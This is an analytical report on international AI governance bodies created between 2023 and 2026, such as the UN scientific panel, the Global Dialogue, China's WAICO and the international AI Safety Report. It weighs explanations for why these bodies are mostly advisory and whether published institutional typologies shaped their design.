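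China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) goes against the pattern of advisory and voluntary bodies appearing first. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored 15 AI bodies and instruments for formality, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They gave WAICO 1 out of 5 before states signed its founding agreement. The UN Panel and Global Dialogue, scored together, got 3, and the EU AI Act got 5. The signed agreement provides for a Council and a Secretariat, so WAICO would score higher now.

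Guey and colleagues, four of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, base their explanation on Morse and Keohane's idea of competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to contest rules made by others. This may be why China wanted a treaty, since a challenger needs legal standing more than the G7 does.

### Rivalry and weak institutions

Roberts and colleagues divide the barriers to stronger AI governance into two kinds. First-order barriers come from rivalry between states. No higher authority can enforce an agreement between them, and governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, so they trust one another even less than usual. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls were undermining the prospects for cooperation.

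The second-order barriers come from the institutions that are supposed to ease such rivalry. Many more states take part than when the UN was founded, the problems are more complicated, mandates overlap and old organisations adapt slowly. Roberts and colleagues note that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to carry out its proposed tools. They also note that every G20 member supports fairness in AI, yet the EU was moving to ban some facial recognition in the name of fairness, while China allows ethnic-recognition technology in the name of social stability.

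If rivalry between the United States and China is the main obstacle, bodies that exclude one of them should be able to go further than bodies that include both. Several AI cases fit this pattern. The Council of Europe convention is a binding treaty that does not include China, and the Chinese-led organisation has a treaty but does not include the United States. The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, which were open to both countries, have very limited mandates.

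Rivalry with China cannot explain why the G7 allies did not bind themselves. China is not a member of the G7, yet the group chose a voluntary code and the Hiroshima reporting framework, which has no checks on what is reported. Roberts and colleagues noticed this problem too. G7 members also disagreed about which instruments to use, with the EU favouring regulation and the United States a lighter touch.

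The Cold War suggests that rivalry alone does not explain why weaker bodies came first. The United States and the Soviet Union still accepted the non-proliferation treaty and the agreement on incidents at sea because both feared the same outcome. Governments do not yet share such a fear about AI.

Roberts and colleagues saw only a slim chance that states would establish several new AI institutions through a strong democratic procedure. The following year, the General Assembly created two by consensus in a single resolution. Roberts and colleagues were right about powers, since neither body has any, but slightly too pessimistic about what governments could agree to create.

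### How much time informality saves

*Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from BIICL, a London research institute for international law, argues that soft law can guide behaviour without the delays and rigidity of hard law. If speed explains why advisory and voluntary bodies came first, informal bodies should start work within months and treaty-based ones should take years. The bodies created since 2023 offer a test of this prediction.

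| Body | Counting from | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Interim report, May 2024 | 6 |
| Institute network | Seoul statement, May 2024 | First joint test, November 2024 | 6 |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7 promise, March 2024 | First company reports, April 2025 | 13 |
| UN Panel | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 21 |
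| Global Dialogue | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | First session, July 2026 | 21 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China's proposal, July 2025 | Not yet operating in November 2026 | Over 15 |
| Council of Europe convention | Opening for signature, September 2024 | Not in force in December 2026 | 27 so far |

The two quickest bodies are small and informal, as expected. The UN Panel and the Dialogue were also created without a treaty, but they took more than three times as long. The number of states involved seems to slow the process about as much as the legal form does. China's proposal went from a speech to a signed agreement in under a year, while the UN took almost 17 months from the Compact to appoint the Panel's members. Treaties are slowest after signature, when each state has to ratify and someone has to hire staff.

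Outside AI, binding rules have sometimes come quickly. The Chernobyl notification convention took effect only six months after the accident. It required little more than a warning, and every government could see why it might want one. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, argues that building a new institution can be quicker and cheaper than changing an old one, which conflicts with the idea that adapting existing bodies is always easier.

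Speed explains which AI bodies came first better than it explains why none has powers. Governments could have started with something quick and strengthened it later. In three years they have added members to the Safety Report's secretariat and questions to the OECD's form, but no obligations. Governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty explains the most cases, and rivalry adds to that reluctance whenever the United States and China are both involved. The idea that governments needed evidence before making rules fits the history least well, because they regulated aviation and ozone before the science was settled.

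### Many bodies and no hierarchy

Political scientists call the result a regime complex, meaning several overlapping sets of rules and institutions that govern an issue, with none in charge of the others. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources. A government that wants advice on AI agents can now turn to the Safety Report, the UN Panel's brief or the Institute network's joint tests, and no rule determines which to follow if they disagree.

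*The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes the field as a variety of young, partly overlapping arrangements. An earlier study by Geith and others coded more than a hundred institutions. According to Guey and colleagues, that study found the field concentrated in Europe, with institutions that differed only slightly in function.

Scholars disagree about whether this arrangement is sensible or is what remains when cooperation fails. Roberts and colleagues make the best case for it. They argue that when one forum stalls, work can continue in another, and that several forums together adapt to new technology more easily than a single agency with a fixed mandate. They cite climate policy as a precedent. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed, attention moved from one central agreement to action by many governments, cities and companies, with the IPCC's reports as common ground.

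Some scholars call AI governance a "weak" regime complex because its institutions seldom work together, and they would strengthen it before creating new ones. They propose common targets, better information sharing and ways to settle conflicts between institutions, among other measures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* says more bluntly that fragmentation "is not a failure", but it deals largely with how companies can cope with incompatible national rules, not with whether those rules protect anyone.

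Roberts and colleagues admit that overlapping standards bodies let companies choose whichever forum they prefer, and that small civil society groups cannot attend every meeting. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, report that participants in a July 2026 discussion expected trouble unless somebody mapped and coordinated the pieces. Chesterman finds the optimism about regime complexes "very glass-half full" at a time when international law has little authority.

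Floridi, a philosopher and one of Roberts's co-authors, goes further, arguing that soft rules without enforcement can be worse than none because they create a false sense of security and so reduce political pressure for real regulation.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the term "regime complex" fits commercial AI reasonably well, since standards bodies, regulators and company boards overlap there. It argues that military and strategic AI, however, belongs to opposing blocs that share no regime, and that better institutional design would not change this.

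The optimists are probably right about functions that many bodies can share. Having two scientific assessments does little harm, and several groups working on how to test models may learn from one another. But a regime complex does not help with a job that none of its members has, so adding more advisory bodies does not provide inspections.

### Will stronger bodies follow or will soft ones replace them?

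The present bodies may lead to stronger ones, as people who call them "first steps" assume, or they may satisfy governments well enough that nobody builds anything else. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, explain when to expect each outcome. Informal organisations complement formal ones when states are unsure about the facts or about what other states want, because they offer a low-risk place to agree on a common approach that formal bodies can then carry out. They substitute for formal ones when states want flexibility, speed, ambiguity or weaker enforcement.

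Both sets of conditions apply to AI. In some precedents, stronger agreements followed weaker ones. The human rights covenants came 18 years after the Universal Declaration. A 1925 protocol banned the use of chemical weapons without providing for inspection, and states agreed on a treaty with inspectors only in the early 1990s. The Basel Committee and the FATF, by contrast, have set standards for decades without a treaty. Neither has become a formal regulator, but both have changed national law in most of the world, so a soft body that takes the place of a stronger one is not necessarily a failure.

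Stix adds that new institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that they "constrain" or "catalyse" what governments try next. Deciding not to found one can have the same lasting effect.

Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the two outcomes.

| Evidence | If stronger bodies are to follow | If soft bodies are replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| How governments use a soft body's work | Binding laws or treaties adopt it | Governments cite taking part as proof that they have acted |
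| What happens when a mandate comes up for renewal | The body gains duties, money or a right to information | Governments renew it unchanged |
| National legislation | It goes ahead alongside the international talks | It waits for them |
| The response to a serious incident | States negotiate obligations | States commission another report or statement |

The evidence so far is mixed on whether non-binding bodies lead to stronger ones. The clearest case of a formal body following a non-binding one is the Chinese initiative, which moved from a declaration in 2023 to a signed agreement in 2026. But the new organisation claims no power over its members, so it is more formal without being stronger. If the EU's AI Office judged companies by the Institute network's testing guide, that would be better evidence that non-binding work can lead to stronger rules.

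Britain's government, by contrast, is currently putting the Manchester Compact ahead of an AI bill of its own. This soft agreement could lead to binding legislation, or ministers could argue that it makes a bill unnecessary.

The lack of a stronger body at the end of 2026 is weak evidence about whether advisory and voluntary bodies lead to stronger ones or replace them, since the human rights covenants also took many years. Replacement may be easier to detect early, because a government that shelves a law usually has to give a reason.

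## Did the typologies influence how the new bodies were designed?

There is little direct evidence that either typology shaped the five bodies. Politics largely explains why governments started with advisory and voluntary arrangements, but scholars may have influenced decisions about who would sit on each body, what it would produce and how often. The most concrete link is Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the Ho typology and went on to lead both scientific assessments. The UN bodies have a better-documented source, an advisory group that surveyed research on AI governance but did not name the works it had read.

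### What would count as evidence

Two institutions can look alike because one copied the other, because both copied a third, or because the problem has only a few sensible solutions. Four kinds of evidence help to separate these cases:

- **Citation:** an official paper on the body's design refers to the typology.
- **Testimony:** someone who designed the body says they used the typology.
- **Distinctive feature:** the body has a feature that appears in the typology and nowhere else.
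- **Shared people:** someone who wrote the typology also worked on the body.

Citation and testimony are the strongest evidence that the typologies influenced the new bodies, although officials sometimes cite research to support a decision they have already made. An unusual feature found in both a typology and a new body suggests copying. If the same people worked on both, that shows only that ideas could have passed between them.

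Ho and colleagues published their paper in July 2023, so any plan that officials had announced before then probably did not come from it. But they discussed their work at seminars in September 2022 and June 2023, so early versions could have reached officials sooner.

A link counts as "documented" if there is a citation, testimony or a distinctive feature. It is "plausible" if the designers had a specific point of contact with the typology and the body resembles something in it. Otherwise the verdict is "no evidence found", which is a weaker claim than "no influence" because governments rarely publish their drafting notes. The verdicts for the Safety Report, the Institute network and the Hiroshima reporting framework are based on dates, public statements and people, not internal design papers.

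### An advisory body with its own list of functions

If scholarship influenced the design of the UN bodies, it most likely did so through the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), which recommended both the Panel and the Dialogue. The UN had planned such a group since 2020, three years before either typology was published. The UN called for experts in August 2023, according to a timeline in its *Governing AI for Humanity* slides, and the group began work that October. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and none of them had written either typology.

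Their terms of reference invited detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, so UN officials had an agency in mind before the members first met. In this case the idea went from an official to the scholars. António Guterres had already spoken about AI governance that June, and Ho and colleagues cite his remarks among the discussions and proposals of a body like their Governance Organization.

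The UN AI Advisory Body published an interim report on 21 December 2023, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* reviewed eleven existing organisations. Six of these (the IPCC, the IAEA, the FATF, the ITU, the aviation agency ICAO and the International Maritime Organization) also appear in Ho and colleagues' paper. The other five include the International Labour Organization, where employers and unions are represented alongside governments, and SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. The body's members concluded that copying any one of the eleven exactly would not suit AI.

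They then proposed seven functions, ordered from softest to hardest, and estimated how long the tasks within each would take to set up. The table shows these alongside the Ho typology.

| Advisory Body's function | Closest function in the Ho typology | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Assess where AI is heading and what it implies | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | 6–12 months |
| Make different governance efforts compatible and ground them in international norms | Support implementation, in part | 6–24 months |
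| Develop and harmonise standards and risk management | Set safety norms and standards | 12–24 months |
| Help countries develop and use AI for economic and social benefit | Distribute and enable access | 12–24 months |
| Collaborate on talent, computing power and data | Distribute and enable access | 12–24 months |
| Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response | None | 36 months |
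| Ensure compliance and accountability | Monitor compliance | 24–36 months |

The Advisory Body's list of functions overlaps a good deal with Ho and colleagues' list, and both groups settled on tasks before choosing institutions. The Advisory Body's members called this "form follows function". But two of Ho and colleagues' eight functions, safety research and control of inputs, have no clear place on the Advisory Body's list. If the Advisory Body had worked from the Ho typology, it would have had to drop safety research, the function that defines one of the typology's four models, the AI Safety Project.

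The members came closest to crediting scholars when they described the 15 narrower tasks behind the seven functions. They wrote that "a survey of existing research on AI governance" had informed these tasks, along with a comparison of nine current initiatives such as the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima process. The survey could well have included Ho and colleagues' paper, which was five months old and among the best-known works on the subject, but the members did not name any of the works they surveyed.

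The Advisory Body's members suggested a "techno-prudential model" that would protect global stability from AI risks, much as central banks try to keep the whole financial system resilient. Bremmer and Suleyman, who proposed the Geotechnology Stability Board, had called their own approach "technoprudentialism" in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2023. The unusual shared term, and Bremmer's role as one of the Advisory Body's two rapporteurs, are good evidence that their design reached the UN report. Maas and Villalobos only reviewed that design, and governments have not built the board.

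### The final report and the question of an agency

The members' final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), contains a long discussion of precedents. It draws four lessons from earlier institutions:

1. Governments need a shared scientific understanding before they can agree on policy, as the IPCC shows.
2. Governments and industry can set strong standards together, as they do through ICAO and the FATF.
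3. Severe risks need international monitoring, for which the Financial Stability Board and the IAEA are examples.
4. Countries should share access to research and its benefits, as CERN and the IAEA arrange in their fields.

The Ho typology uses most of the same precedents for similar purposes. The members also wanted a global fund for AI to apply lessons from Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the two partnerships that Ho and colleagues chose as models for their Frontier AI Collaborative.

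The section on institutional models is the most natural place to cite a typology, but it has no footnotes. Elsewhere, the members cite academic works, including conference papers on the openness of AI systems. They also used a February 2024 UN staff paper that analysed the UN system's own institutional models and functions. UN officials therefore had an in-house study and did not need an outside typology to learn what bodies such as the IAEA do.

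The members warned against spending too much effort looking for the best analogy. They thought no existing scientific panel suited AI well enough to copy directly. They listed the limits of the nuclear comparison and noted that an early plan to pool nuclear fuel had not worked as intended. They found CERN a better guide to sharing resources, although AI needs a more distributed approach than particle physics.

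They did "not currently recommend" creating the agency. Their consultations had convinced them that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. Feedback on the interim report included the point that states would need treaty obligations before anyone could enforce them. Some groups had nevertheless asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

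The members left open whether an agency might be needed later. They described what could justify one, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody can contain, or that nobody can trace to a person, company or state. They also listed jobs it might do, such as investigating incidents and verifying that states keep their obligations. They acknowledged that AI may move too fast for a response that starts only after a threat has appeared.

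Ho and colleagues had raised some of the same considerations about incentives and intrusive monitoring. But the members also gave a reason that the scholars could only guess at in 2023, which was that governments had told them they did not want an agency.

### What governments adopted

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. Governments turned two of them into institutions through resolution 79/325, in altered form.

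| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| An independent scientific panel | The UN Panel, created in August 2025 |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | The Global Dialogue, once a year |
| An exchange that registers and compares AI standards | Not part of resolution 79/325 |
| A network of centres that train people and share computing power | Not part of resolution 79/325, which encourages UN agencies to support capacity-building |
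| A global fund for AI | Still a target of $3 billion in voluntary donations |
| A framework for AI training data | Not part of resolution 79/325 |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | No new office in the resolution; the UN's digital office coordinates a shared secretariat |

The two proposals that governments adopted needed the least money. The members had estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind donations such as computing time.

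The timing makes it hard to say whether the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI influenced the diplomats negotiating the Global Digital Compact or they influenced it. The Advisory Body released its final report on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Heads of state adopted the Compact, which called for the Panel and the Dialogue, three days later. Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months, so they did not take its wording from the final report. But the Advisory Body's members had briefed member states in January, March and April 2024, and their interim report had been public since December 2023. Ideas probably passed in both directions during those months.

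The details of the Panel's design are better evidence of the Advisory Body's influence, because they differ from the IPCC's and the Ho typology gives little guidance on them.

| Feature | Advisory Body's proposal | UN Panel | IPCC | Ho typology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 30–50 members | 40 members | Hundreds of authors | Not specified |
| Main report | Every year | Every year | Every five to seven years | Not specified |
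| Candidates | States nominate, and people may put themselves forward | Open call, with due consideration for states' nominees | Governments and observer organisations nominate; the Bureau may add others | Broad geographic representation, with scientists predominant in working groups |
| Length | 3–5 years at first, then a review | Three-year terms, with a review in 2027 | Permanent | Not specified |

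The Advisory Body's members also recommended that the Panel build on the Safety Report, whose interim edition they cited, and the Panel has since relied on the report's synthesis. The documented influence here passed from the Safety Report to the Panel through the Advisory Body and involved neither typology.

### The same words from a common source

In the Compact, governments asked for a panel to provide evidence-based assessments of AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, but named no precedent for it. The United Nations elements paper of February 2025, in which officials summarised member states' views, mentions no scholar or existing panel. The July 2025 draft of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 does not name the IPCC or any other model body.

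The draft contains one borrowed phrase, in which governments call for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Ho and colleagues had used similar wording in 2023, when they wrote that a Commission might aim to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". This similarity does not by itself show that the negotiators copied the scholars.

But Ho and colleagues had openly taken the phrase from the IPCC, which the negotiators also knew. *International AI Institutions* also quotes it as the IPCC's mantra. The shared wording therefore does not show that the negotiators had read either paper.

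Evidence supports influence only to the extent that it would be less likely without influence. Suppose, for illustration, that negotiators who had read the Ho typology had a 90% chance of using the phrase, and negotiators who knew only the IPCC had an 85% chance. The ratio of the two chances is about 1.06, so someone who started out thinking influence was 50% likely would move to about 51%.

The Panel's details are stronger evidence of influence. To illustrate with invented numbers, if negotiators who followed the Advisory Body would have arrived at a similar size, schedule and open call seven times in ten, and negotiators who ignored it only one time in ten, the match is seven times as likely under influence. Someone who began 50% confident that the negotiators had followed the Advisory Body would become almost 88% confident.

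The models in the Maas-Villalobos typology cover most of what an international organisation can do, so almost any body that governments might have created would resemble at least one of them. A resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the typology influenced a body's design. The fit test's "close" and "partial" verdicts measure similarity, so they cannot show where a design came from.

### People who worked on both

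Bengio is the only one of Ho's ten co-authors who went on to lead any of the five bodies. He took up one of his two roles early enough to shape the design and the other too late, so only the first could be evidence that the typologies influenced it.

Yoshua Bengio had real power over the design of the Safety Report. The British government commissioned him as chair, with the final say on the report, four months after the Ho typology appeared. The typology had suggested that "less institutionalized" scientific panels might suit fast-moving AI, and Bengio came to run one. He almost certainly remembered the idea, but he was one of eleven authors, and the government had decided to commission a report of this kind by the time it announced his role. It also had an obvious reason to choose him apart from the paper, since he is among the most prominent computer scientists.

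He could not have influenced the UN Panel's terms as its co-chair, because governments fixed them in August 2025 and the Panel's members elected him in March 2026. He may have contributed earlier in another way. The United Nations list of the Advisory Body's consultations includes the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, on which he sat, in January 2024, and Mila, his research institute in Montréal, in February. The list gives only events and dates, so it does not show whether he attended or what anyone discussed.

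Robert Trager, who also co-wrote the Ho typology, co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its researchers sent the UN negotiators the 2025 proposal for an Advisory Council with power over the Panel's text. This is a documented case of people connected to the typology advising the designers directly, but their main suggestion was not adopted.

The Ho typology and the Advisory Body are also connected through Google and OpenAI. Three of the typology's authors worked at Google DeepMind, and two worked at or for OpenAI. The Advisory Body's members included James Manyika, a senior Google executive who co-chaired it, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Colleagues may well have discussed the paper, but there is no public evidence that they did.

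The Advisory Body shared more people with the Safety Report than either shared with the typologies. Three Advisory Body members, Zeng Yi, Hiroaki Kitano and Amandeep Singh Gill, also sat on the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2024 as the nominees of China, Japan and the UN. Some of the people who designed the UN Panel therefore knew first-hand how the Safety Report worked. That could explain why the Panel, like the Safety Report, lets members record disagreement without giving them a veto. But the Panel's own members chose that rule in 2026, and Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, is a likelier source.

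### The panel that France and Canada proposed in 2018

Diplomats already had the idea of an IPCC for AI in 2018, when France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, five years before the 2023 scholars' proposals. *International AI Institutions* describes the support the panel received from researchers. Kemp and others wanted it to measure, track and forecast progress in AI, with a full assessment every three years and quick assessments of special issues in between. Mialhe wanted a large global group of experts whose work would prepare the way for international governance.

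The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, in which governments and experts worked together on projects and reports. The partnership never adopted the IPCC's procedure, in which governments approve a scientific text. The Advisory Body listed the partnership among the international initiatives that left out much of the world, and recommended that the new UN panel work with it.

This history weakens the case that the 2023 typologies influenced the design of the new bodies, because the typologies' most successful idea had an older source. Ho and colleagues cite Mialhe's 2018 article in support of a Commission, along with a March 2023 proposal by Rees and others for a G20 panel on technological change. They present the Commission as a version of what several people had already suggested.

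Second, some older proposals match the real bodies better. The quick assessments of special issues that Kemp and others proposed are closer to the UN Panel's thematic briefs than anything in the Ho typology, and they also resemble the Safety Report's Key Updates. This does not show that Kemp influenced either body, because once enough people have written proposals, it is easy to find one that resembles a new body.

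The 2018 plan may have affected the later bodies in a different way, by showing governments what happens when such a panel depends on a small group of founders. The Advisory Body's members criticised selective membership at length. They argued for a universal panel because so many countries took part in none of the main initiatives outside the UN, a reason that did not depend on the typologies.

### Summits and ministers' deadlines

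Summit timetables explain several features that none of the typologies cover. The Safety Report's writers had to finish each edition in time for a summit. A short deadline is easier to meet when a chair has the final word than when a plenary of governments does, so the Safety Report might have looked much the same if Ho and colleagues had never suggested lighter panels.

The Institute network has a similar explanation. By the Seoul summit, several governments already had institutes of their own, and the simplest thing for them to announce was that the institutes would work together. In July 2023, Ho and colleagues had named a planned British taskforce on AI models and a proposed American-led research institute as possible starts to joint safety research, but they were describing plans that governments had already made. The British taskforce later became the country's AI Safety Institute.

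Five months before the Seoul summit, the United Nations Advisory Body also suggested in its interim report that the new institutes be linked. It hoped this would prevent competing frameworks and incompatible standards, which is close to the aim of the network's joint tests. But the countries that built the network mostly had institutes of their own, and they could have thought of linking them without the UN.

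The Hiroshima reporting framework grew out of a G7 process that began two months before the Ho typology appeared. Ministers asked the OECD, which already collected information on AI policy, to monitor their code of conduct. Ho and colleagues describe this kind of self-reporting scheme, but governments had used self-reporting for decades in areas from climate to human rights.

### Verdicts

No link to either typology reaches "documented".

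| Body | Link to the typologies | Better-supported source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Bengio co-wrote the Ho typology and had wide control over the report; it resembles the lighter panel described there | The IPCC, which Britain's institute named as an inspiration, and the summit timetable | Plausible |
| UN Panel | The Advisory Body's unnamed survey of research; possible contact with Bengio in 2024 | The Advisory Body's own proposal and the IPCC | Plausible |
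| Global Dialogue | A general resemblance to a model in the Maas-Villalobos typology | The Advisory Body's proposal, which cites the link between the IPCC and the climate conferences | No evidence found |
| Institute network | None beyond shared interest in joint safety research | National institutes that already existed, and the Seoul summit | No evidence found |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | None; the G7 process began before the Ho typology appeared | G7 ministers and the OECD | No evidence found |

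The Safety Report has the stronger of the two "plausible" links, because an author of the typology helped to decide how the body would work. The link to the UN Panel is indirect, and a stricter reader could call it "no evidence found" because no typology appears in the papers that governments negotiated from. The Global Dialogue is rated lower because Ho and colleagues described no political forum, and diplomats would already have known the examples that Maas and Villalobos give, such as the G7 and the climate conferences. A more generous reader could still call that link "plausible", because the Advisory Body drew on the same survey of research for its ideas on regular meetings.

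These verdicts could change if the Advisory Body's staff published the list of works in their 2023 survey, which would show whether it included either typology. They could also change if Bengio or the British officials who drafted the Safety Report's rules explained where the idea of a chair with the final word came from.
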